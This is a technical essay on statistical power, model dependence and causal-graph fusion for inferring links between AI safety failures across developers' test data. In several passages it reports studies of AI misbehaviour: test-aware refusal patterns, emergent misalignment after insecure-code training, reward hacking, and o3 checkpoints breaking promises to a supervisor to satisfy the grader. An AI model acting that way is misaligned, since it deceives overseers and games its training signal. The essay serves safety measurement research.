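*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) accepts a benchmark as an anchor between older and newer models only if it has at least ten scores from each period and still separates the newer models. Ten benchmarks met these criteria. An anchor can change while keeping the same name. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the company Artificial Analysis had recalculated its index at least five times without renaming it, and that the same models' scores typically fell to between 56% and 88% of their earlier values. The study therefore treats a benchmark as a new item whenever most models' scores change between versions.

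Models can serve as anchors too. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divides a large set of questions into parts and links them through the models that answered every part. A and B could link their compliance tests by running both on the same open models, even if the tests had no requests in common.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted item response models to safety benchmarks, using results from 29 to 82 AI models for each benchmark. Samples of this size can give unstable results. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench requests that best separated the models in one half kept only 28% of that power in the other. Adding assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%.

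Item response models can also partly check for test awareness, because they predict which requests a model will refuse, given its overall tendency to refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models, on only some requests, that they were in a test and should be as cautious as possible. This produced unusual patterns of refusals, and the method flagged at least 80% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%. A model that was more cautious on every request would not produce such a pattern, so an auditor would need an earlier score to detect the change.

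Linking can't reconcile two tests that rank the models differently. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) gives each benchmark its own curve for converting ability into a score. Every curve rises with ability, so the models rank in the same order on every benchmark unless the analyst adds a correction. No rising curve could convert multiple-choice sycophancy scores into open-ended ones for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, because each model is ahead of the other in one of the two formats. If A used one format and B the other, they would have to treat the results as two variables.

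## Are there enough models to test for independence?

Both screens in the running example are findings that reinforcement learning (S) and harmful compliance (F) are unrelated once reward hacking (R) or sycophancy (Y) is held fixed. A standard test can't establish this. If the p-value is below 0.05, the analyst concludes that the variables are related. If it is higher, they may be unrelated, or there may be too few models to detect the relation. Many causal search algorithms treat any p-value above the threshold as independence. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo, 2014) calls this "a slight but common abuse of classical statistics".

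The same mistake is easy to make with safety results. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. They found a correlation of −0.032 between the two rates and concluded that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its harmful compliance. But even if the 21 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.46 to 0.41, so the data are also compatible with a fairly strong relation in either direction.

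### How many models a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a relation that exists. For a correlation r, an analyst can calculate it with Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation whose sampling error is close to a bell curve and depends only on the number of models, n. For S and F, which correlate at 0.28:

```
z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.28 / 0.72) = 0.288
standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)
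```

At the 5% level, an estimate counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of samples to pass that line, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

```
0.288 × √(n − 3) = 1.96 + 0.84   →   n = (2.80 / 0.288)² + 3 ≈ 98

With 20 models:  0.288 × √17 = 1.19
                 power = P(Z > 1.96 − 1.19) ≈ 22%
```

Here Z is a standard bell-curve variable. The other correlations in the two tables are stronger and easier to detect:

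| Relation | Correlation | Power with 20 models | Models needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and F | 0.28 | 22% | 98 |
| S and Y | 0.40 | 42% | 47 |
| S and R | 0.50 | 62% | 30 |
| R and F | 0.56 | 74% | 23 |
| Y and F | 0.70 | 95% | 14 |

The relation between S and F, the two ends of the chain, is the weakest, and the two-screen argument starts from it. The full version of the argument requires ten significant relations, including the one between S and F in each company's table. With 20 models each, companies A and B would both detect that relation only about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22), so they would almost never be able to make a prediction about R and Y.

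Testing for a screen requires even more data. Holding one variable fixed changes the standard error to 1/√(n − 4). If the remaining correlation between S and F across A's 20 models were zero, the 95% interval would still run from −0.45 to 0.45. If reinforcement learning also had a direct effect that left a correlation of 0.2, A would miss it about 87% of the time and wrongly report a screen. A would need about 386 models to narrow the interval to ±0.1.

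### How one wrong decision spreads

Suppose A has 20 models and detects that S is related to R and R to F, but misses the relation between S and F. A search algorithm then sees two unrelated variables that are each related to a third, which is the pattern of a collider:

```
Truth:         S → R → F
A's result:    S → R ← F
```

A would conclude that reward hacking doesn't cause harmful compliance, and that reducing reward hacking would leave harmful compliance unchanged. A had correctly detected that R and F are related, but the error about S and F reversed the arrow between R and F.

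A could check the collider with one more test. If the collider were real, S and F would have a correlation of about −0.39 among models with the same R. They are unrelated among those models, so A would probably detect no correlation and might suspect a mistake. But a test on 20 models would detect a correlation of −0.39 only 38% of the time, so failing to detect one is weak evidence against the collider.

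If B also has 20 models, there is a 61% chance that both companies miss the relation between S and F. Their graphs would then agree, and any combined graph would wrongly rule out both failures as causes of harmful compliance. If only one company misses it, their graphs conflict. IOD would pool the two p-values, but even the best way of combining two sets of 20 models has only about 39% power.

### Related models

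These calculations assume that each model is an independent observation. Language models rarely are, because developers make many versions from one base model, reuse data and methods across releases, and train models on other models' outputs.

*TokenPrint* (2026) traces models' origins by measuring how similar they are. After a correction for shared vocabulary, its similarity scores average 0.33 for models and their fine-tuned versions, 0.25 for successive generations and 0.17 for unrelated models. Training a Llama-based model on another model's outputs raised its similarity to that model by 0.10, although the two shared no weights. Such traces can persist through further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve models that other teams had developed from two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and found signs of DeepSeek-R1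 in all twelve.

Survey statisticians have a rough formula for the loss. If n models come in families of m, and two models in the same family correlate at ρ, then

```
effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
                 = 98 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18
```

With a within-family correlation of 0.5, 98 models in families of ten provide about as much information as 18 independent models, and the power to detect the relation between S and F falls from 80% to about 20%. Adding more versions of the same base models helps very little, because with ten families and the same correlation, the effective number of independent models cannot exceed 10 / 0.5 = 20.

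The formula is exact for an average. For the correlation between S and F, it is about right if all the models in a family had the same amount of reinforcement learning. If S instead varied within families as much as F does, both would have a within-family correlation of 0.5. The formula should then use their product, 0.25, which would make the 98 models equivalent to about 30 independent ones.

There is little direct evidence on ρ for safety failures. Most published figures measure whether two models get the same questions right, which they may do because some questions are easy. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The models' results on individual questions correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families, and Bugaud estimates that the 17 are worth about three independent voters. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software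 Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were worth about 1.6.

The right value also depends on the behaviour. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models on moral questions while they played assigned characters. Model family explained nearly all the differences between models on one measure and none on another. Harmful compliance may resemble the first measure. Al Hasan and Biswas found that harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% on one benchmark across the Llama generations they compared, and that Qwen models consistently refused few harmless requests. They infer that post-training shapes these behaviours more than size does. If so, their 21 models provide fewer than 21 independent observations, and the interval from −0.46 to 0.41 is too narrow.

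A and B may not know which of their models are related. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests of whether one model was trained independently of another. The tests rely on the order of the training data for A's model, so A could run them on B's models without revealing that order. An outside auditor would need at least part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

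### Checkpoints and test items

Developers can easily get extra rows of data from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. One training run can produce dozens. But 50 checkpoints that correlate at 0.9 with each other provide only about as much information as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 independent models.

A can use checkpoints to see how harmful compliance changed as reinforcement learning progressed in that run, but not to see the effect of anything that stayed the same throughout, such as the base model. Checkpoints can also create misleading correlations between behaviors that drift during training. If reward hacking and sycophancy both rose steadily, they would correlate almost perfectly across the 50 checkpoints even if neither affected the other.

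Models trained in separate runs from one base model can have very similar patterns of right and wrong answers. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* describes 20 variants of a Qwen model that differed in their instruction data, length of training and random seed. Any two variants' patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.94. The 20 variants form 190 pairs, but each variant belongs to 19 of them, so the paper's analysis doesn't treat the pairs as 190 independent observations.

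Test items are even more plentiful, but they are used to answer a different question. Suppose A has ten models trained with little reinforcement learning and ten trained with a lot, gives each model 200 harmful requests, and finds average compliance rates of 10% and 14%, respectively. Suppose also that the models' true compliance rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points within each group.

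| Unit of analysis | Standard error of the 4-point difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 responses, treated as independent | 1.0 points | 0.0001 |
| 20 models, 200 requests each | 2.5 points | 0.12 |
| 20 models, unlimited requests | 2.2 points | 0.09 |

The top row shows that these ten heavily trained models comply with requests of this kind more than these ten others do. To learn whether reinforcement learning is associated with higher compliance in models generally, A has to use the lower rows, where the p-value is 0.09 even with unlimited requests.

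*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explicitly treats the models as fixed and the questions as a random sample, which suits its purpose of ranking six particular models. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses a similar approach to estimate whether Anthropic's models refuse biology requests more than other companies' models do. Its margin of error allows for repeated answers to the same prompt but not for repeated answers from the same model, even though the prompt accounts for only 2.2% of the variation in refusals. The result therefore applies to the models tested and can't show that something in Anthropic's training would produce the same difference in its next model.

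### A test on incomplete clinical data

Medical researchers face many of the same problems but have more data. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) combines two sets of records from a Swiss hospital for people with spinal cord injuries. One has 250 records about pressure injuries (bedsores) that patients developed in hospital, and the other covers 266 operations on such injuries. The sets share nine variables, and many individual values are missing.

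An independence test that skips incomplete records can only use rows that contain both variables and everything held fixed. If a share π of each variable is missing at random and d variables are held fixed, the number of usable rows is

```
usable rows = n × (1 − π)^(2 + d)
            = 250 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 42     (30% missing, three variables held fixed)
            = 250 × 0.7⁷ ≈ 21     (five held fixed)
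```

Li and colleagues tried three tests designed to work with missing values. On simulated data with linear effects and no missing values, all three detected every relation. On three standard networks of discrete variables, with 250 rows, none had more than 30% power, even when no values were missing. When the two sets of hospital data were pooled, one of the tests found no variables related to patients' length of stay.

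They therefore fill in the gaps, using a method called causal graph fusion:

1. Put all the patients in one table with only the shared variables, and learn a PAG from it, using the fact that measurements at admission come before later events.
2. Learn a PAG for each set of records, with the shared graph as a constraint. If the shared graph has no edge between two variables, forbid that edge in both sets. Then add any edges of the shared graph that are still missing.
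3. Fill in each missing value from the variables that the graph marks as most informative about it, and repeat until the results settle.

In simulations with 6 to 30 variables and 200 to 1,000 rows, fusion raised the F1 score of the graphs from about 0.63 to 0.71. The comparison method differed only in learning each graph without the shared one.

The formula for usable rows applies to safety tests. If 30% of A's results were missing at random, only 20 × 0.7³ ≈ 7 of its 20 models would have all three results needed to test whether R screens off S from F. Power was also low on discrete data, so reducing safety tests to pass or fail could make dependence harder to detect.

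The gain from fusion is less likely to carry over, because its simulated rows were independent and numbered in the hundreds. Fusion also fills gaps only within each set of records, so it would not produce a sycophancy score for A's models or an edge between R and Y. R and Y have no usable rows as a pair, whatever number the formula gives.

Fusion could even remove A's and B's best evidence. Their shared graph would contain only S and F, joined by an edge, and the second step would add that edge to A's graph. The edge would correctly show that reinforcement learning affects harmful compliance, but A's graph would no longer show that the whole effect passes through reward hacking. Similarly, in the hospital data, the shared graph linked age and two blood measurements to length of stay. Other variables screened off these links almost entirely in each set's own full graph, but fusion put them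 back.

Forbidding edges can also spread an error, because a relation that the shared graph misses disappears from every set of records. Here, it did not harm predictions of length of stay. When Li and colleagues switched off the parts of the method one at a time, only the added edges made a difference.

Two of the researchers' precautions would be useful for analyzing AI safety tests. The 266 operations involved only 174 patients, so the researchers also tested their predictions on patients who had no operations in the training data, and most of the accuracy scores fell by 0.04 to 0.12. An analyst of safety tests could hold out whole model families in the same way. The researchers also discarded a predictive model that predicted pressure injuries almost perfectly, because it relied on which values were missing. In A's and B's pooled table, a blank in the sycophancy column would likewise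 show that an AI model is A's.

Li and colleagues found no edge from any of their three markers of kidney function to any outcome, although kidney function is known to be linked to slow wound healing. They report this as a limit of what their data can detect, not as evidence that kidney function has no effect.

### Weighing contradictory results

With few models, some test results will be wrong, and a set of wrong results may fit no causal graph at all. Hyttinen and colleagues run every possible independence test, give each result a weight, and look for the graph that contradicts the smallest total weight. They compare three ways of setting the weights:

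- Treat every detected relation as certain, then choose the graph that satisfies the most independences. A failure to detect a relation then counts only as a reason to prefer a simpler graph.
- Give every result a weight of 1.
- Give a result with probability P a weight of ln(P / (1 − P)), so that doubtful results count for little.

A p-value is not the probability that two variables are unrelated, so the third option needs a Bayesian test, which compares how well the data fit a relation and no relation. Suppose A's 20 models happen to show exactly the true correlations. With even prior odds and a common approximation (the Bayesian information criterion), the two findings of independence would get these weights:

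| Finding | Probability | Weight | Graph that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and F are unrelated | 0.664 | 0.68 | S → R → F |
| S and F are unrelated with R held fixed | 0.817 | 1.50 | S → R ← F |

Both graphs agree with all the relations A found, and no graph fits all the findings. The first two weighting schemes would give a tie. The third favors the true chain, because the chain contradicts only the weaker finding. But if the errors in the two tests are independent, the chain is only about 2.3 times as probable as the collider.

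Hyttinen and colleagues simulated 200 six-variable linear systems with 500 rows of data each. The third scheme outperformed the other two and the standard PC algorithm (a relative of FCI that assumes no hidden common causes). In a separate four-variable example, the final graphs contained clearly fewer errors than the test results used to build them. A cautious version of PC, which leaves doubtful arrows undecided, was also accurate but gave a complete answer in only 58 of the 200 cases.

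The method works with overlapping datasets, but it could take half an hour with seven variables and took several hours in many cases with eight. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery from Multiple Interventions over Overlapping Variable Sets* (2014) presents a faster alternative, COmbINE, which ranks the constraints by their p-values and satisfies as many as it can.

Weighting can correct an error only if another result contradicts it, so it can't help if A and B both miss the relation between S and F and their other results are consistent. The weights also overstate the evidence if the models are related, because the Bayesian test treats each model as an independent observation. Hyttinen and colleagues found that even with 900 independent rows, their test never gave an independence a probability above 0.9, because a very weak relation is always hard to rule out.

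### Comparing graphs from different variables

Faller and colleagues use another check that doesn't require a second dataset. They run the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables and see whether the resulting graphs can all be parts of one larger graph. If the graphs can't, either the algorithm's assumptions are false or there is too little data.

Their example has the same structure as A's mistake. Suppose A also records the amount of refusal training (T), which affects harmful compliance but not reward hacking. A runs the PC algorithm twice:

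```
Variables R, F and T:    R → F ← T     reward hacking causes harmful compliance
Variables S, R and F:    S → R ← F     harmful compliance causes reward hacking
```

The first graph is right, because T and R are unrelated and F is a collider. The second is wrong, because S and F appear to be unrelated. The arrow between R and F points in opposite directions in the two graphs, so A knows that at least one graph is wrong, though not which. In Faller and colleagues' version, the misleading independence is a violation of faithfulness that holds even with unlimited data. Repeating the analysis on different samples of rows would therefore give the same wrong arrow, and only changing the variables reveals the error.

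They turn the check into a score, roughly the share of variable pairs for which the graphs give contradictory causal effects. In 100 simulated datasets, graphs with worse scores tended to have more wrong edges, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the number of edges in the true graph. When they used the score to choose between two settings of an algorithm, they picked the better setting or an equally good one in 72% of the datasets. On real protein measurements, where the algorithms mostly did poorly, two of the four had medium to bad scores, and the two with good scores had made the fewest errors.

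A useless method can still pass. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts the variables by entropy, draws an arrow from each variable to all the later ones, and adds a hidden common cause to every pair. Leaving out a variable doesn't change the order of the others, so the graphs never contradict each other. The same would be true if the method sorted the variables alphabetically. A good score is therefore informative only if the method's graphs are specific enough that they could contradict each other. Faller and colleagues give no threshold for how good the score should be.

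A and B could each run the check on their own tables if they recorded enough variables. They couldn't run it on the pooled table, because the score compares each partial graph with one learned from all the variables together. They could compare their two graphs only on the variables they share, which are a single pair, S and F. If both companies had missed the relation between S and F, the graphs would still agree.

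## What do controlled training experiments add?

So far A and B have only compared models that they trained for other reasons. They could also train models to find out what one training factor does.

Earlier, A took 30% of its training text from a certain source (U) and B took 10%, and nobody could tell how much of the 8-point gap between their failure rates (12% and 4%) the source had caused. Suppose A now trains new models with 10% of their text from that source, changes nothing else, and finds that they comply with 7% of harmful requests. All of these models are A's, so D, the effect of all other differences, is zero:

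```
F_old − F_new = β × (U_old − U_new) + D
       12 − 7 = β × (30 − 10) + 0    →    β = 0.25
```

Each percentage point of text from the source adds 0.25 percentage points to the failure rate. A learned this without data from B or a causal graph, because the experiment separated the source's effect from that of the company using it. If the source has the same effect on B's models, A can also attribute 5 points of the original gap to the source and 3 to everything else.

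Experiments also need fewer models. When A compared ten lightly trained models with ten heavily trained ones, the standard error was 2.2 points even with unlimited requests. Repeated runs of a single recipe should differ much less than those models did. If their standard deviation is 1 point instead of 5, two runs with each share of text give a standard error of √(1/2 + 1/2) = 1 point. But the result applies to that recipe, and others may respond differently.

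It is hard to change only one thing in a training experiment. If developer A removes text from one source, it must either train on less text or replace it with other text, and either could affect the failure rate. Good experiments therefore include comparison groups that show which part of the change affected it.

### Four experiments on language models

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who took safety-trained models and trained them further on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

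Two comparison groups did not show the effect. One was trained on secure code, so further training on code was not the cause. The other was trained on insecure code presented as educational material, so insecure code was not enough on its own. The context in which the model gave the code apparently mattered. A spreadsheet column for the share of insecure code would not show this difference, because two developers could have the same share but quite different failure rates if only one took the code from security courses.

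*Reward hacking.* *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, showing that training a model to openly hack its rewards increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. This is close to the arrow A and B want to find, from reward hacking (R) to another failure. The effect again depends on context. Developers can weaken it by narrowing the gap between what they ask for and what training rewards, for instance by telling the model during training that the hack is allowed, though some unwanted behaviour can remain.

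*Reinforcement learning and the grader.* Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, studied whether reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's attempts. This inclination is normally hard to observe because, when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model following the grader behaves just like one following the developer.

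The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Højmark and colleagues did this with an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, and counted broken promises in about 300 attempts for each copy:

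| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies differ only in their beliefs about what the grader and the leadership want, so each difference in behaviour is an effect of those beliefs. The conflict between grader and leadership is essential because, when Højmark and colleagues tried documents about only one authority, models inferred the others' wishes from it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

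The individual percentages are less informative than the differences. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

Comparing the early and late checkpoints is weaker evidence than comparing two copies of the same checkpoint. Continued training in this run caused the change, but features of the run other than its length could be responsible. Højmark and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that the models had simply become more responsive to documents about any authority. They tested harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law, while their preferences among those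 three stayed comparatively flat. Comparing the checkpoints still can't separate the effect of the amount of reinforcement learning from the effect of the kinds of tasks in it, and it covers only one run.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and later tampering did not easily restore it. But filtering out toxic or generally harmful text does not seem to stop models from being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues trained models on text filtered in this way and speculated that a model sometimes needs to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

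So a filter can change what a model is able to do without changing which requests it complies with. A's and B's harmful-compliance tests might therefore give different results for the same filter. A scorer that requires specific harmful details could show an improvement even if one that counts any real answer shows none.

The experiments cover different columns of the table:

| Training factor changed | Failure measured | Left out |
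|---|---|---|
| Insecure code in further training | harmful answers to general prompts | the same code in the original training text |
| Training to reward hack | misbehaviour on unfamiliar prompts | reward hacking that nobody trained deliberately |
| More reinforcement learning in one run of o3 | siding with the grader, including by breaking promises | safety training; other mixes of tasks |
| Filtering of text on biological threats | dangerous knowledge | willingness to help, except in separate tests of other filters |

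No row reports reward hacking, sycophancy, harmful compliance and the amount of reinforcement learning for the same models. An analyst still has to combine such results with other tables to place them in one causal graph.

### Adding experiments to the tables

An experiment gives a fusion method more information than ordinary data do, because setting a variable stops its usual causes from affecting it. If developer A sets each model's reward hacking at random, neither reinforcement learning nor a hidden factor determines it any longer, so anything still related to reward hacking must be one of its effects.

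*Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) shows how to combine experiments with overlapping variables. The method assumes linear effects but allows hidden common causes and loops in which variables affect each other. In each dataset, a variable is altered, observed or missing. When an experimenter randomizes one variable with a variance of 1, its covariance with an observed variable equals its total effect on that variable, summed over every directed path the experiment leaves intact.

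The method breaks these effects into parts. Suppose that A randomly sets both reinforcement learning (S) and reward hacking in the same models and observes harmful compliance (F). The overall effect of S on F must satisfy

```
effect of S on F = (effect of S on R) × (effect of R on F, with both set)
                   + (effect of S on F, with both set)
                 = 0.50 × 0.56 + 0 = 0.28
```

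In this experiment, A would measure the 0.56 and the 0. The 0.50 and the 0.28 are unknowns, and other experiments supply more equations that contain them. With enough equations, an analyst can solve for every effect and then work out the arrows.

Hyttinen and colleagues also prove that a set of experiments is enough if, for every ordered pair of variables, at least one experiment alters the first and observes the second in the same models. They call this the pair condition. If an experiment is missing for any pair, two different systems may fit all the data. For example, if A alters R and observes F, B alters Y and observes F, and each uses only its own tests, nobody alters R and observes Y, or alters Y and observes R. Altering several variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed. Four well-chosen experiments are enough for six variables, and six are enough for 20.

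Few collections of existing experiments meet this condition, so Hyttinen and colleagues add the assumption of faithfulness. In one of their examples, an experiment alters V1 and records V2 and V4, while a second dataset records V2, V3 and V4 without altering any variable. Their algorithm correctly infers that neither V1 nor V3 directly causes the other, although no dataset contains both. It also infers that V4 does not directly cause any of the other variables, although no experiment altered V4. It cannot determine whether two other possible direct effects exist.

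They then simulated 100 systems of six variables and ran five randomly designed experiments on each. More than half of the true arrows remained undetermined, even with unlimited data. Without the faithfulness assumption, the algorithm could determine very little about any arrow. In finite samples, its conclusions quickly became unreliable once they depended on more than simple tests of whether two variables are related. Experiments that researchers designed without planning to combine them may therefore leave much of the graph undetermined.

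COmbINE, the algorithm in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery from Multiple Interventions over Overlapping Variable Sets*, does not require linear effects, but it excludes loops. It works in four steps:

1. Learn a PAG from each dataset.
2. Translate each edge, missing edge and collider into a logical rule about the full graph. For a dataset in which someone altered R, the rule applies to the full graph without the arrows into R.
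3. If the rules conflict, drop those with the weakest statistical support.
4. Use a general-purpose solver to find the edges and arrowheads that appear in every graph that satisfies the remaining rules.

The algorithm can handle about 100 variables if the graph has few edges, whereas an earlier program that allowed loops could handle about 12.

COmbINE also accounts for the possibility that two failures share an undisclosed cause. Suppose that altering reward hacking leaves sycophancy unchanged and altering sycophancy leaves reward hacking unchanged. Then neither causes the other, but an undisclosed factor U might still raise both. Neither experiment can reveal this shared influence, because the first cuts the link between U and reward hacking and the second cuts the link between U and sycophancy. Results on both tests from models in which neither failure was altered could reveal it.

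COmbINE's main application to real data used measurements of proteins in human immune cells. The instruments could measure only about 30 variables per run, so the biologists, like A and B, had tables that shared only some of their variables. But each instrument could measure about 10,000 cells a second, and each cell provided a row of data, whereas AI developers have to train a new model for each row.

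### Handing over the altered models

In the running example, A and B had narrowed the possible graphs to two orders of the failures, before they added the assumption of linear effects. They can settle the order with one experiment, but only if both companies take part. The graphs below show what happens when one of them sets a failure at random, which removes the arrow into it:

```
                  Reward hacking first     Sycophancy first

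Nothing altered   S → R → Y → F            S → Y → R → F
A alters R        S     R → Y → F          S → Y     R → F
B alters Y        S → R     Y → F          S     Y → R → F
```

Suppose first that A alters R and runs only its own tests, which measure S, R and F. Under either order, a directed path leads from R to F, and no path connects S to either of them. A therefore finds that R is related to F and that S is unrelated to both, so it can't tell which order is true. The size of R's effect on F doesn't help, since it is 0.56 in both cases.

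The same is true if B alters Y and runs only its own tests. B measures S, Y and F, and finds that Y is related to F with an effect of 0.70 and that S is related to neither. Even if A and B ran both experiments and shared every result, they would still not know the order.

Now suppose that A alters R and hands the models to B, which tests them for sycophancy:

- If reward hacking comes first, the arrow from R to Y is still there, so R and Y are related. S and Y are unrelated, because S could reach Y only through R.
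- If sycophancy comes first, R and Y are unrelated, because the only edge between them was the arrow into R. S and Y are still related.

The two orders now predict different results, so the result shows which is correct. The same argument covers the two graphs in which a hidden common cause of S and the first failure replaces the first arrow. Altering that failure cuts its link to the hidden cause, but it stays related to S if left alone. B could instead alter Y and hand its models to A, since one handover in either direction is enough.

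Each order predicts one relation and rules out another. A and B therefore don't have to treat a failure to detect something as proof of its absence, which was a serious problem with 20 models. If reward hacking comes first and A varies it as widely as it varied before, R and Y should correlate at 0.80. By the earlier formula, about ten models give an 80% chance of detecting that:

```
n = (2.80 / 1.099)² + 3 ≈ 9.5
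```

The relation between S and Y would remain if sycophancy came first, but it is only 0.40, so detecting it with the same power would take 47 models. That is still fewer than the 98 models that A needed to detect the relation between S and F.

The handover would also expose the system of cancelling effects described earlier. If A altered R there and ran its own tests, it would again find an effect of 0.56 on F and no relation between S and F:

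```
Effect of R on F:   0.80 + 0.89 × (−0.27) = 0.56
Effect of S on F:  −0.47 + 0.89 × 0.53    = 0.00
```

B's sycophancy test would reveal the difference. Each unit of reward hacking would lower sycophancy by 0.27 units, whereas in the true chain it raises sycophancy by 0.80.

In practice A can't set a model's reward hacking exactly, but it could train a randomly chosen group of models on tasks with loopholes that earn reward, and the rest on tasks without them. Reinforcement learning would still partly influence reward hacking, so S could be related to Y under either order and would no longer provide a check. But A and B could compare sycophancy in the two groups. If the loopholes affect sycophancy only through reward hacking, a difference between the groups shows that reward hacking comes before sycophancy.

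That condition can fail if the grader is a language model that rewards flattery, because flattery is then one of the loopholes. Training on that loophole would raise sycophancy directly, so the groups would differ even if sycophancy came first. A would have to choose loopholes unrelated to pleasing anyone, such as tampering with the checks on a program.

Researchers have already done something like this handover. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models to reward hack, and Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly these models sided with the grader. For the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the gap in the grader's favour on one coding habit was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues' shorter account, adds that the gap moved far less in a model based on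 Kimi K2.5, which Redwood judged to have taken up reward hacking less strongly. Because one organisation altered reward hacking and another measured siding with the grader in the same models, the result supports a causal link from the first to the second, which neither organisation's usual tests would have been enough to support alone.

### Interactions and the mix of tasks

Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that require two. Suppose that A tests a data source and extra reinforcement learning, and that the failure rates are:

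| | Little reinforcement learning | A lot of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the source | 10% | 12% |
| With the source | 12% | 40% |

If A starts from the top left and changes each factor in a separate experiment, it finds that each adds 2 points. It would expect 14% from both together, but the true figure is 40%. A has to train all four combinations to discover this. Five factors that are each present or absent give 32 combinations, and A would need several runs of each.

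Interactions of this kind are plausible because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries. Geodesic, a research group, uses a toy model to study how a model's initial tendencies affect what it learns during reinforcement learning. One pattern it examines is that behaviour that is already common gains more. A data source that slightly raises the initial rate of a bad habit could then have a large effect if heavy reinforcement learning follows, but almost none if the reinforcement learning is light.

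The mix of training tasks may matter as much as the amount of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. (An environment is a type of task together with its scoring.)

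More varied environments weaken narrow tricks relative to the general strategy of working out what the grader wants, because each trick earns reward less often. Suppose a model makes 10,000 scored attempts, spread evenly across environments that each have their own loophole. With ten environments, training can reward each loophole up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, it can reward each one only about ten times. The general strategy can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough.

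This is a problem for A's and B's tables because S, which records how much reinforcement learning a model received, would be the same for the model with ten environments and the one with 1,000. If variety affects reward hacking, two companies could find different effects of S without either making a mistake. They should therefore also record the number and kinds of environments, and vary them separately from the amount of training.

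### From experiments to frontier models

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the o3 test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. Olmo's training may have been less varied, or there may have been less of it, but the two models differ in far more than their reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show which condition was missing. Finding in one run that reinforcement learning leads a model to side with the grader therefore does not yet establish a general rule about language models.

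Controlled experiments can include more training runs if each run resembles real training less closely. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained artificial agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most salient features of the environments drove how the agents behaved in new ones. With so many sequences, they could study the effect of training history in a way that nobody could with one run of o3. But their agents were small, and the features salient to them may not be salient to a language model with a detailed understanding of its own training.

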